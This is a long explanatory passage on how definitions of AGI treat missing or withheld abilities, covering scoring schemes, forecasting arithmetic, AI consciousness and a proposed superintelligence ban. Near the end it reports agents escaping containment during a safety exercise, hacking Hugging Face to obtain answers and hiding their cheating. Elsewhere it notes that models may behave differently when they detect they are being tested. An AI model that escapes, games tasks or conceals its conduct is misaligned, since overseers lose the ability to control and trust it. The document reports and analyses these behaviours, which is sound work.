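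The ban would be difficult to apply because whether a laboratory "knowingly" risks creating consciousness depends on which theory of consciousness is used to judge it. The ban might cover most large AI projects under a permissive theory and none under a strict one. In *Artificial consciousness, emotions, dreaming and ethics*, Bryson is less worried about the risk because she thinks it is probably impossible to build the kind of aversion animals experience when they suffer. She adds that people probably shouldn't build it even if they could.

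In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which would combine fluent language, memory, an empathetic personality and claims about its own experience. He saw no evidence that current systems were conscious, but thought companies could build one that seemed so within two or three years, mostly with existing technology. He feared that many people would believe it was conscious and campaign for AI rights. He therefore wanted developers to leave out signs of consciousness, for example by making sure that an AI never claims to suffer or to want a life of its own. McCarthy had given much the same reason for keeping robots from looking sad.

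The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that solving one of two problems can make the other worse. The first is that millions of people may see a human-like mind in a chatbot that has none. The second is that a machine might become conscious in a form so alien that nobody recognises it. If developers train every model to deny having feelings, fewer users will be fooled, but researchers will learn nothing from the denials, because a conscious model would make them too.

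Suppose one company sells a chatbot that feels nothing but begs users not to close the window, and another has a laboratory system that suffers but can't speak. Suleyman's rule would stop the begging but wouldn't help the laboratory system. Metzinger's ban might prevent the suffering, if the laboratory knew of the risk, but it would leave the chatbot on sale. A company can change how conscious a system seems in the next version, but whether the system feels anything is a research question that a design rule can't resolve.

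### What a human-level system could lack

A human-level machine could probably do without an animal's fear of death and the bodily side of emotion, such as nausea or a racing heart. It would still need to do much of what these help people do, such as rank options, stop deliberating when time runs out, notice emergencies and avoid damaging itself. It would also need to understand emotions well enough to work with people. Engineers can build each of these functions without trying to make the machine feel anything, though a machine that learns from human writing may pick up more human emotion than they intended.

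Curiosity may be replaceable too. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that AI is unlikely to share human emotions just because they are useful in the human brain. For example, the laboratory system that chose experiments by counting bits of uncertainty did not need curiosity to pick the better test.

Nobody yet knows whether a machine could do the full range of human work without being conscious. No known task requires consciousness, but people are the only beings known to do all of this work, and they are conscious while they do it. One kind of work might require real feeling by definition. A grieving customer may want a companion who shares the grief, which a machine without feelings could not do, even if it said the right words.

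## How definitions of human-level AI treat missing abilities

A machine that can't share a customer's grief falls short of human level under some definitions but not others. The gap probably wouldn't count in the surveys of AI experts, whose instructions exclude tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself. It wouldn't count for researchers at Google DeepMind either, because they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what a system can do rather than what it feels. Definitions also differ on whether clumsy hands, rules against acting alone, or an inability to learn after release count against a system. People can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

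Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five kinds of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests or the efficiency of learning new skills, and the result under economic definitions was unclear without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so other judges might have scored them differently.

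### The expert surveys and OpenAI's charter

The expert surveys' standard for human-level AI, as Aguilera Briones restates it, is that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical tasks such as loading laundry and fixing pipes, so a machine that lacks these hard-to-build skills doesn't meet the standard. Abilities withheld by design don't count against a machine, because respondents consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone lets them.

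The condition about cost complicates this. Suppose a person charges $100 for a job that a machine does for $20, but a rule requires a supervisor to approve the machine's actions, which takes $90 worth of time. The machine then costs $110. A respondent who thinks only about what is feasible should leave out the supervisor, but one who looks at actual prices might conclude that the machine isn't yet good enough.

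OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. The word "most" means a system could qualify while lacking some abilities that are hard to build, though it is unclear whether the ability to do physical work is one of them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company did not mean its definition to include physical work. Abilities that nobody pays for, such as enjoying strawberries, don't count. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that putting economic value first is a contentious choice about what matters.

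Whether a system with withheld abilities counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter depends partly on the words "highly autonomous", which could mean either able to work alone or allowed to work alone. If they mean able, a system that has to ask permission may still qualify. If they mean allowed, OpenAI could keep any system from qualifying by requiring approval, then turn it into AGI immediately by dropping the requirement.

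*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. Under this definition, a system with every human ability would not count as AGI if OpenAI never sold it.

### Putting autonomy on its own scale

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions before proposing their own, which rates performance and autonomy separately. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT at the lowest level, "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

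The autonomy scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an independent agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people may still choose a lower one. A driving examiner, for example, would want the candidate to drive even if the car could drive itself. Withholding a permission therefore lowers a system's autonomy level without changing its AGI level. In this framework, physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI.

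"Levels of AGI" says that demonstrating the required abilities should be enough for a system to count as AGI, even if it is never deployed, since legal and ethical obstacles may keep a capable system out of use. But the paper also calls for tests that resemble the conditions in which people really use AI. These two aims conflict when an ability is hard to draw out. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle because it draws better than most people, but says it might be only competent in practice because most users can't write good prompts for it.

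The definition also includes learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, two skills that restrictions can hide. For example, a system that must ask before every action cannot show that it knows when asking is necessary.

Aguirre puts autonomy back into the definition by describing AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He reserves "full" AGI for systems that match top experts at essentially every cognitive task, which no single person does. He avoids the term "human level" because people differ greatly, and because a machine will be far ahead of them in some abilities and behind in others.

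Aguirre wants developers to withhold autonomy by building "Tool AI", which can be very capable but stays out of the overlap. His definition suits this goal because he cares about whether AI could replace people or escape their control, and an approval rule affects both. But an operator can remove such a rule in seconds. Aguirre asks for "guaranteed control", so a rule that is only a setting would probably not satisfy him.

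### Ten domains and a single score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived this theory from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and most modern IQ tests are based on it. The paper groups the abilities into ten domains worth ten points each.

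| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These totals, usually given as 27% and 57%, are now out of date. In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only the same two models. A month later, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's scores to represent the best AI. Newer models would probably do better, at least on vision. But the scale stops at what a well-educated adult can do, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the proof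 of the Riemann hypothesis would not have added any points.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's motors and sensors. That is reasonable when a robot fails because its fingers are too weak, but less so when a person can steer the same robot through the task by remote control, as people did in the RoboWits puzzles. In such cases the robot lacks skill, so leaving out movement and touch also leaves out part of a hard mental ability.

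Most language models cannot keep learning after release, partly for technical reasons and partly by their developers' choice. A model that couldn't learn would get the same zero for storing memories as one whose developers had switched learning off. The score also does not measure permission to act, although it includes planning as part of reasoning.

### What different averages do to a gap

An ordinary average allows strengths to make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers this misleading, because someone who reasons brilliantly but remembers nothing is not nine-tenths of a capable adult. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

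Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root. Setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. For a system that scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, the results are

arithmetic: (9 × 100 + 10) ÷ 10 = 91

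geometric: (100⁹ × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 79

harmonic: 10 ÷ (9/100 + 1/10) ≈ 53.

Fourati's measure is the average of Mₚ as p runs from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

He points out that 24% is much closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which GPT-5 Pro scored about 18%. This is weak support because the two tests have different scales.

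GPT-5's low score depends heavily on how Fourati handles its zero for storing memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had replaced them with 1% of full marks, the mean would have been about 39%. Going from no memory to almost no memory would therefore more than double the score, though it would hardly matter to a user.

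Withholding an ability also lowers strict averages sharply. Suppose the domain with a score of 10 in the worked example is long-term memory, and the system scores 10 only because its owner has switched off most of its ability to save what it learns. With the feature on, it would score 90, and all three averages would be about 99. The arithmetic mean would rise by 8 points and the harmonic mean by 46, without any research. A strict average makes sense when a low score reflects a real bottleneck, but it can make a company's policy change look like a scientific breakthrough.

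### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that would score ten faculties separately instead of giving a single average. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, testers would work out what share of people the system outperforms. These people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, doing the same tasks with the same tools.

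If a system beat the median person in nine faculties but fell below the median in one, its profile would show that weakness. The profile is harder to summarize than a single score such as 57%, but it keeps a hard-to-close gap visible without letting it outweigh the other results.

Burnell and colleagues' framework includes controlling a body or robot under "generation", so clumsy hands could lower a system's profile. DeepMind's earlier framework, by Morris and colleagues, did not require physical skill. Burnell and colleagues accept that touch and smell could help a machine cook, but leave them out of the detailed list because it is unclear how important these senses are for intelligent behaviour.

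They also distinguish abilities from tendencies, such as a willingness to take risks. In practice, a test of ability can reflect both. A model that refuses a chemistry question for safety reasons gets no marks for it, just like a model that can't answer it, unless the testers record refusals separately.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and that a memory test becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. Equipment can greatly affect a system's score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and infer its goal without instructions. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from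 one request to the next, so most of the original shortfall came from the lack of a way to keep that reasoning, not from a lack of intelligence.

### The 2026 dispute over human-level intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that it does. They start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They argue that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way.

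Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for human-level AI into three tiers, according to a University of California account by Johnson. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. The group thought the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and the mathematical results of the following autumn are strong evidence for the third in at least one field.

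Some definitions of human-level AI don't require initiative, a body or efficient learning, and most of the dispute about them is over these omissions. Defenders of these definitions concede that language models seldom act unless a user gives them a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions accurately and could be intelligent without starting anything itself. They argue that a body isn't necessary either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. They also don't count it against models that they need far more data than a child, because a chess master who trained for ten years can play as well as one who trained for one.

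*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) supports them on two of these points. It treats emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as human properties that intelligence does not require. On this view, an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only followed instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. The paper argues that intelligence does require grounding, a connection between a system's ideas and some environment it learns from, but that a digital environment could provide it.

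In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, while companies now train models to do well on known tests. They compare models to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded even with new photographs, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

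Quattrociocchi and colleagues count economic definitions among the recent changes, but usefulness in industrial and military operations was already part of the definition in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, the earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Morris and colleagues cite.

Better evidence comes from a comparison of how people and models judged news sources. They often gave the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers. Average accuracy would not show this weakness.

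According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, generalise unreliably, and depend on people to set tasks and check the results. These are different kinds of gap. Reliable generalisation looks hard to build, because companies have spent heavily on it and systems still lack it. Developers have mostly either not built persistent goals or withheld them, so the absence of such goals is poor evidence about what developers can build. Dependence on people may come from weak skills, rules or both.

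Part of the reply is also out of date. It dismisses AI's mathematical proofs as mostly quick recombinations of known techniques for isolated and sometimes obscure problems. That fairly describes some early results, but not the Riemann proof or the results OpenAI released in October. The point about long work holds up better, since even the best agent failed most of XLANG Lab's office jobs.

Chen and colleagues have good reason to discount initiative, because nobody has shown that developers tried and failed to produce it. They need a different defence for discounting the body, because skilful hands are hard to build into machines. Several commenters on Daily Nous noticed this, including Daniel Story, who objected that Chen and colleagues define AGI by comparison with humans and then accuse people who ask for a body of human-centred bias. Will Conner added that Hawking had a body and set his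 own goals. Chen and colleagues could reply that they are measuring only cognitive ability, but then they need to explain why planning a grip or judging a distance is not cognitive. Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't list clumsy hands among the shortcomings either.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, objects more to the question than to the argument, and criticizes Chen and colleagues for treating general intelligence and AGI as the same thing. The debate resumed in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

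### One system under four definitions

Suppose a company has a system that matches the best professionals at every kind of work with text. It can also control a robot, but drops half the dishes it picks up. Company rules require it to get approval before sending, buying or deleting anything. Engineers have let it run without approval on a copy of the company's network, where it did just as well.

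| Definition | Clumsy hands | Approval rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Count against it | Makes no difference | Not yet human-level |
| OpenAI's charter | Matter if physical jobs are a large enough share of valuable work | Counts against it if "autonomous" means permission | Unclear |
| Levels of AGI | Make no difference | Lowers only its autonomy level | AGI, if it can also learn new skills and do most other cognitive tasks |
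| Aguirre's overlap | Make no difference | Keeps its autonomy low | A powerful tool, not full AGI |

If the company dropped the approval rule, the system could immediately become AGI by Aguirre's definition, and perhaps by OpenAI's, but the experts' verdict would not change. If the company instead solved the problem with the dishes, the system would come closer to the experts' standard, but Aguirre would still call it a tool. Neither change would affect the system's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, where it would lose points only for weaknesses the example doesn't mention, such as poor hearing.

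Each of these verdicts is correct under its own definition. A union negotiating for warehouse workers needs to know about the dishes, and a safety inspector needs to know about the approval rule. A verdict becomes misleading when someone uses it to answer a question that belongs to a different definition.

### A rule for counting missing abilities

A better score would separate gaps that need research from those that need only a decision. A tester could count hard gaps against the system, test withheld abilities with the restriction off wherever that is safe, and list reserved tasks separately. For unelicited abilities, the tester should use the best available tools and prompts. Unbuilt abilities should count only if the definition specifically requires them.

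Suppose a tester gives a system 100 tasks. It completes 70 and fails 13. Company rules block another 12, and the law reserves the last 5 for humans. The tester switches off the blocks in an isolated copy of the system, which then completes 9 of the 12 and fails 3. Leaving out the reserved tasks, the results are

as deployed: 70 ÷ 95 ≈ 74%

with restrictions off: (70 + 9) ÷ 95 ≈ 83%.

The company could close the gap between these two numbers by changing its rules. The remaining 16 failures need further investigation, since one system's failure doesn't prove that a task is hard for every system. The tester can still examine the skills behind the reserved tasks, for example by giving the system the evidence from a mock trial, but a good result would not make the system a juror.

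The three extra failures are the reason to test withheld abilities instead of giving credit for them. A supervisor who must approve every action also catches mistakes. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right may look almost perfect under supervision, but if nobody corrects it and it can't recover by itself, it will finish a 40-step job without a mistake only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). ExxonMobil's data agent might do worse without a supervisor, so it should not get credit for independence merely because it has an approval rule.

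Waymo's cars, which California has banned from freeways, are a useful test of the rule. Ordinary freeway driving should count as an ability they have, and handling construction closures as a hard gap. Waymo could check for improvement by staging closures on a private track. A tester who looked only at the ban would give the cars no credit for freeway driving, and their average safety record alone would not show the problem with closures.

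The rule works less well for a model whose developers filtered biology out of its training data. Testers can't simply switch the missing ability on, and teaching the model the missing material could be dangerous. They could instead test an unfiltered model of the same design, as O'Brien and colleagues did with harmless questions. The result would show what developers know how to build, but not what the filtered model can do. Anyone reporting a score therefore has to specify whether it describes one system or the state of the technology.

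Learning after release is a similar case. If a company has built this ability but keeps it off, a tester should switch it on and measure it. Until a company demonstrates the ability, it should count as hard to build.

### Abilities that nobody has seen in use

One objection to counting withheld abilities is that nobody can confirm an ability that a system never exercises. A company could claim that its assistant would run a business very well if the rules allowed it. Testing the system with the restriction off answers part of this objection, but an isolated copy of a network doesn't include angry customers or unexpected laws, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

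Rare failures are a further problem. If a system fails with probability f on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that f is below a certain value, the tester needs enough flawless runs to make this chance 5% or less, which takes roughly

n = 3 ÷ f.

To show that it makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 jobs, an unsupervised agent would have to complete about 3,000 jobs without one. Such a test is practical for sorting email but not for running a chemical plant, where even one failure during testing could be unacceptable.

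Some abilities that people want to withhold from machines, such as deception, can also be dangerous to test. Morris and colleagues lean towards including such skills in tests of AGI, provided that testers keep the system isolated, but they warn that publishing the tests could help malicious users train for those skills.

Supervised work can supply some of the missing evidence. Before each request for approval, the system could record whether it judges approval necessary. If people change its plans only in cases it had marked as needing approval, that is good evidence that it can identify when it needs approval. Doctors in training earn independence in a similar way, by making decisions that a senior colleague checks. But the record can't show how the system would recover from a mistake nobody caught, or what it would do if it believed nobody was watching.

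A withheld ability that nobody can safely test should therefore count as unconfirmed, and the score should be a range. If the tester in the earlier example could not switch off any of the 12 blocks, the system might be able to do none, some or all of those tasks. Its score would be between 74% and 86%, and a company that wanted credit for the higher figure would have to find a safe way to demonstrate the blocked abilities.

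## What the distinction does to forecasts and legal thresholds

Most forecasts give a single date for human-level AI, and most laws have to draw a single line between what is allowed and what is forbidden. Both can obscure whether an ability is missing because more research is needed or only because developers haven't decided to build it. The date depends both on when developers will know how to build human-level AI and on whether any of them will build it. AI Impacts lists the second point among the questions its definition leaves open, including whether the system must actually have been built and whether it must be on sale at a particular price.

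The two parts can be written as a product. For any year,

P(exists by then) = P(feasible by then) × P(someone has built it by then | feasible by then),

where the vertical bar means "given that it is". Suppose there is an 80% chance that human-level AI will be feasible by 2035 and, if it is, a 50% chance that someone will have built it by then. The chance that it exists by 2035 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

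If a forecaster multiplies the chance that an ability can be built by the chance that someone builds it, the second number has to be conditional on the ability being possible to build. A forecaster who puts the overall chance that someone builds it at 40% has already allowed for the possibility that nobody can. Multiplying that 40% by a 0.8 chance that it can be built would count the technical doubt twice and give 32%.

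Two forecasters can agree on when human-level AI will become feasible and still give different dates for its arrival. Suppose Ana thinks somebody will almost certainly build it as soon as it is feasible, while Ben expects laws and caution to hold developers back for some years.

| Year | Feasible (both) | Built if feasible (Ana) | Exists (Ana) | Built if feasible (Ben) | Exists (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
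| 2030 | 50% | 90% | 45% | 40% | 20% |
| 2035 | 80% | 90% | 72% | 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 60% | 54% |

If we draw straight lines between these points, Ana's chance passes 50% in about 2031 and Ben's in about 2039. Someone who saw only these dates would think Ana and Ben disagreed about the pace of research. If Ben thought the chance of anyone building it would never rise above 50%, his overall chance would never pass 50% either, and he would have no median date.

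Splitting the forecast also shows which number a piece of news should change. Figure's progress with chores in unfamiliar homes was a reason to raise the first number, but it was little evidence of what developers will choose to do. A new law mostly affects the second number, though some laws would affect both. A ban on training large models, for example, would also slow research and delay the date when human-level AI becomes feasible. Forecasters therefore need to state whether their first number assumes that research continues as usual.

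### Why two survey dates were 69 years apart

The best-known survey of AI researchers mostly measured the first number. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They told respondents to assume scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all human occupations would become fully automatable by 2116.

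Respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the 69 years between these dates can't be the time society would take to adopt the machines. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, and the second date should be no later than the first.

Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Nearly all of the gap therefore seems to come from how the questions were framed. The 2022 survey also found a gap, with equivalent dates of 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart.

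One likely cause is the order of the questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for several specific jobs, including surgeon, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about such a job probably led them to give a later date for all occupations. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well defined, whereas an occupation includes the awkward parts that nobody writes down.

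Both dates are now outdated. The estimate for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and respondents to the 2023 survey answered three years before AI's mathematical results of 2026. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts about narrower outcomes. These include scores on a hard mathematics benchmark, which depend on feasibility, and the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, which depends on both feasibility and adoption. The answers don't give a date for human-level AI, but their meaning is much clearer.

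### A forecasting question that depends on a model car

Forecasting sites avoid some of this vagueness by fixing in advance what would settle a question. A long-running question on one of them, Metaculus, asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system has to meet four conditions:

1. It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can send text, images and audio.
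2. It scores at least 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad test of knowledge.
3. It gets at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt.
4. Given suitable robotic equipment and instructions written for people, it assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.

The model car is the condition most likely to determine the date. Rivière and Denain put similar work, such as assembling furniture, at the earliest of their five stages. A kit also takes many steps. If it took 200 and a robot had a 99% chance of getting each one right, the robot would finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time. The wording about suitable equipment means that a lack of good robotic hands doesn't excuse a failure, though somebody still has to provide the hands.

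Whether a system passes the Turing test depends partly on its developer's choices. The system has to persuade determined judges that it is human, but many developers train their models to admit that they are machines. To pass, a company would have to train or permit a model to lie about this for two hours. The forecasting question also requires a public announcement, so a system that met every other condition in secret would not settle it. A company may also see little commercial reason to have its most advanced model build a toy Ferrari.

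So a forecast of 2032, for example, on this question is largely a forecast about robotics. It would be a poor guide for a lawyer or accountant who wants to know when AI could do their job, because a system could match them at everything they do years before it could assemble the car. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI that includes no robotic task. Part of the difference between the two forecasts reflects how much longer people expect robots to take, but the questions also differ in other ways.

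### Why most developers holding back may not be enough

For a withheld ability, the second number in the forecast depends on how many developers could build it as well as on how cautious each one is. If n developers decide independently and each has a probability p of building it, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of building an ability that could be withheld, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To reduce that overall chance to 10%, each developer's chance would have to fall to about 1%.

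The chance that someone builds an ability that could be withheld depends more on the least cautious developer than on the average one. If nine developers each have an independent 1% chance of building it and a tenth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one does is 54%, although the average is about 6%. Demand for agents raises the chance for every developer that sells them. Publishing a model's weights increases the number of developers, because it adds anyone who can easily restore a missing ability. If 1,000 people could restore it and each had an independent 0.5% chance of trying and succeeding, the chance that at least one would is more than 99%.

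However, developers don't really decide independently. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders reports both statements in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

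Links between developers can change the 65% a great deal. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance would be 10%, because there would in effect be only one decision. A shared rule falls somewhere in between. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rule holds, in which case each developer has only a 1% chance of building the ability. If the rule collapses, each has a 46% chance. A given developer's overall chance is still 10% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46%), but the chance that at least one builds it is now

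0.8 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.54¹⁰) ≈ 28%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the collapse of the rule, after which somebody is almost certain to go ahead.

Imitation can also raise the chance that at least one developer builds the ability. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If fear of losing such a race raised each developer's chance of building it from 10% to 20%, the overall chance would rise from 65% to 89%. Copying a rival that has already built the ability doesn't change the overall chance, but it does increase the number of developers that have it.

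Companies that would each pause if the others did can all carry on indefinitely, because each is waiting for the others to stop. Companies have also made promises that depend on their own tests and judgement of the danger rather than on what rivals do. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop, halt or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them.

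A law can bind every developer in one country, but its effect on the overall chance also depends on what developers elsewhere do. Suppose six of the ten developers are American and a US ban reduces their chance of building the ability to zero. If the other four each stay at 10%, the overall chance falls from 65% to 34%. If those four respond by trying harder and each one's chance doubles to 20%, the overall chance falls only to 59%. The ban would make the ability more likely to appear only if each foreign developer's chance rose above about 23%. A supporter and an opponent of a national ban could use this threshold to pinpoint their disagreement about how strongly foreign developers would react. The calculation leaves out who builds the ability first, which matters a great deal to people who see AI as a race between countries.

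### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for a national ban of this kind, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23, 2026. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is still a useful example because it has to define what it bans.

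Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the Sanders bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people intellectually in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Developers would also have to stop work on "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

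The bill also bans systems that show any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions and hack into computers
- help people to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

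Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this list already covers systems in use. One listed trait is enough to ban a system, and the ban applies to developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, even inside a company. The sponsors state in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in the research. Whether that speedup counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the ban on automating research has no such qualifier.

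The criticism is largely right about the wording. A court might decide that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which would exclude models that still need human researchers. But other traits are harder to interpret in a way that excludes such models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. The sponsors might reply that they want the bill to cover models like these. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs.

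A bigger difficulty is that the bill bans capacities, while some of the danger comes from tendencies. Almost any model that can write a convincing villain has some capacity to deceive. Training it to be honest can make it less likely to deceive, but doesn't remove that capacity. A ban on the tendency would fit the danger better, but would be harder to enforce, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

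Developers could leave out some of the listed traits more easily than others. Filtering the training data can remove much of the knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon. Denying a model access to its own weights and code would stop it from modifying itself, but a court would have to decide whether a model without that access still has the "capacity" to do so. The ability to speed up AI research is probably the hardest to leave out, because much of it is ordinary skill at programming and mathematics, and a company that removed that skill would lose much of what its customers pay for.

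Some violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and according to Reason, the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company may own a model with a banned trait that its tests have failed to reveal. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so the company might not be guilty if the trait came as an honest surprise, but it could be if it deliberately tested badly. That would give companies a reason to test thoroughly, but it might also discourage them from recording what they find.

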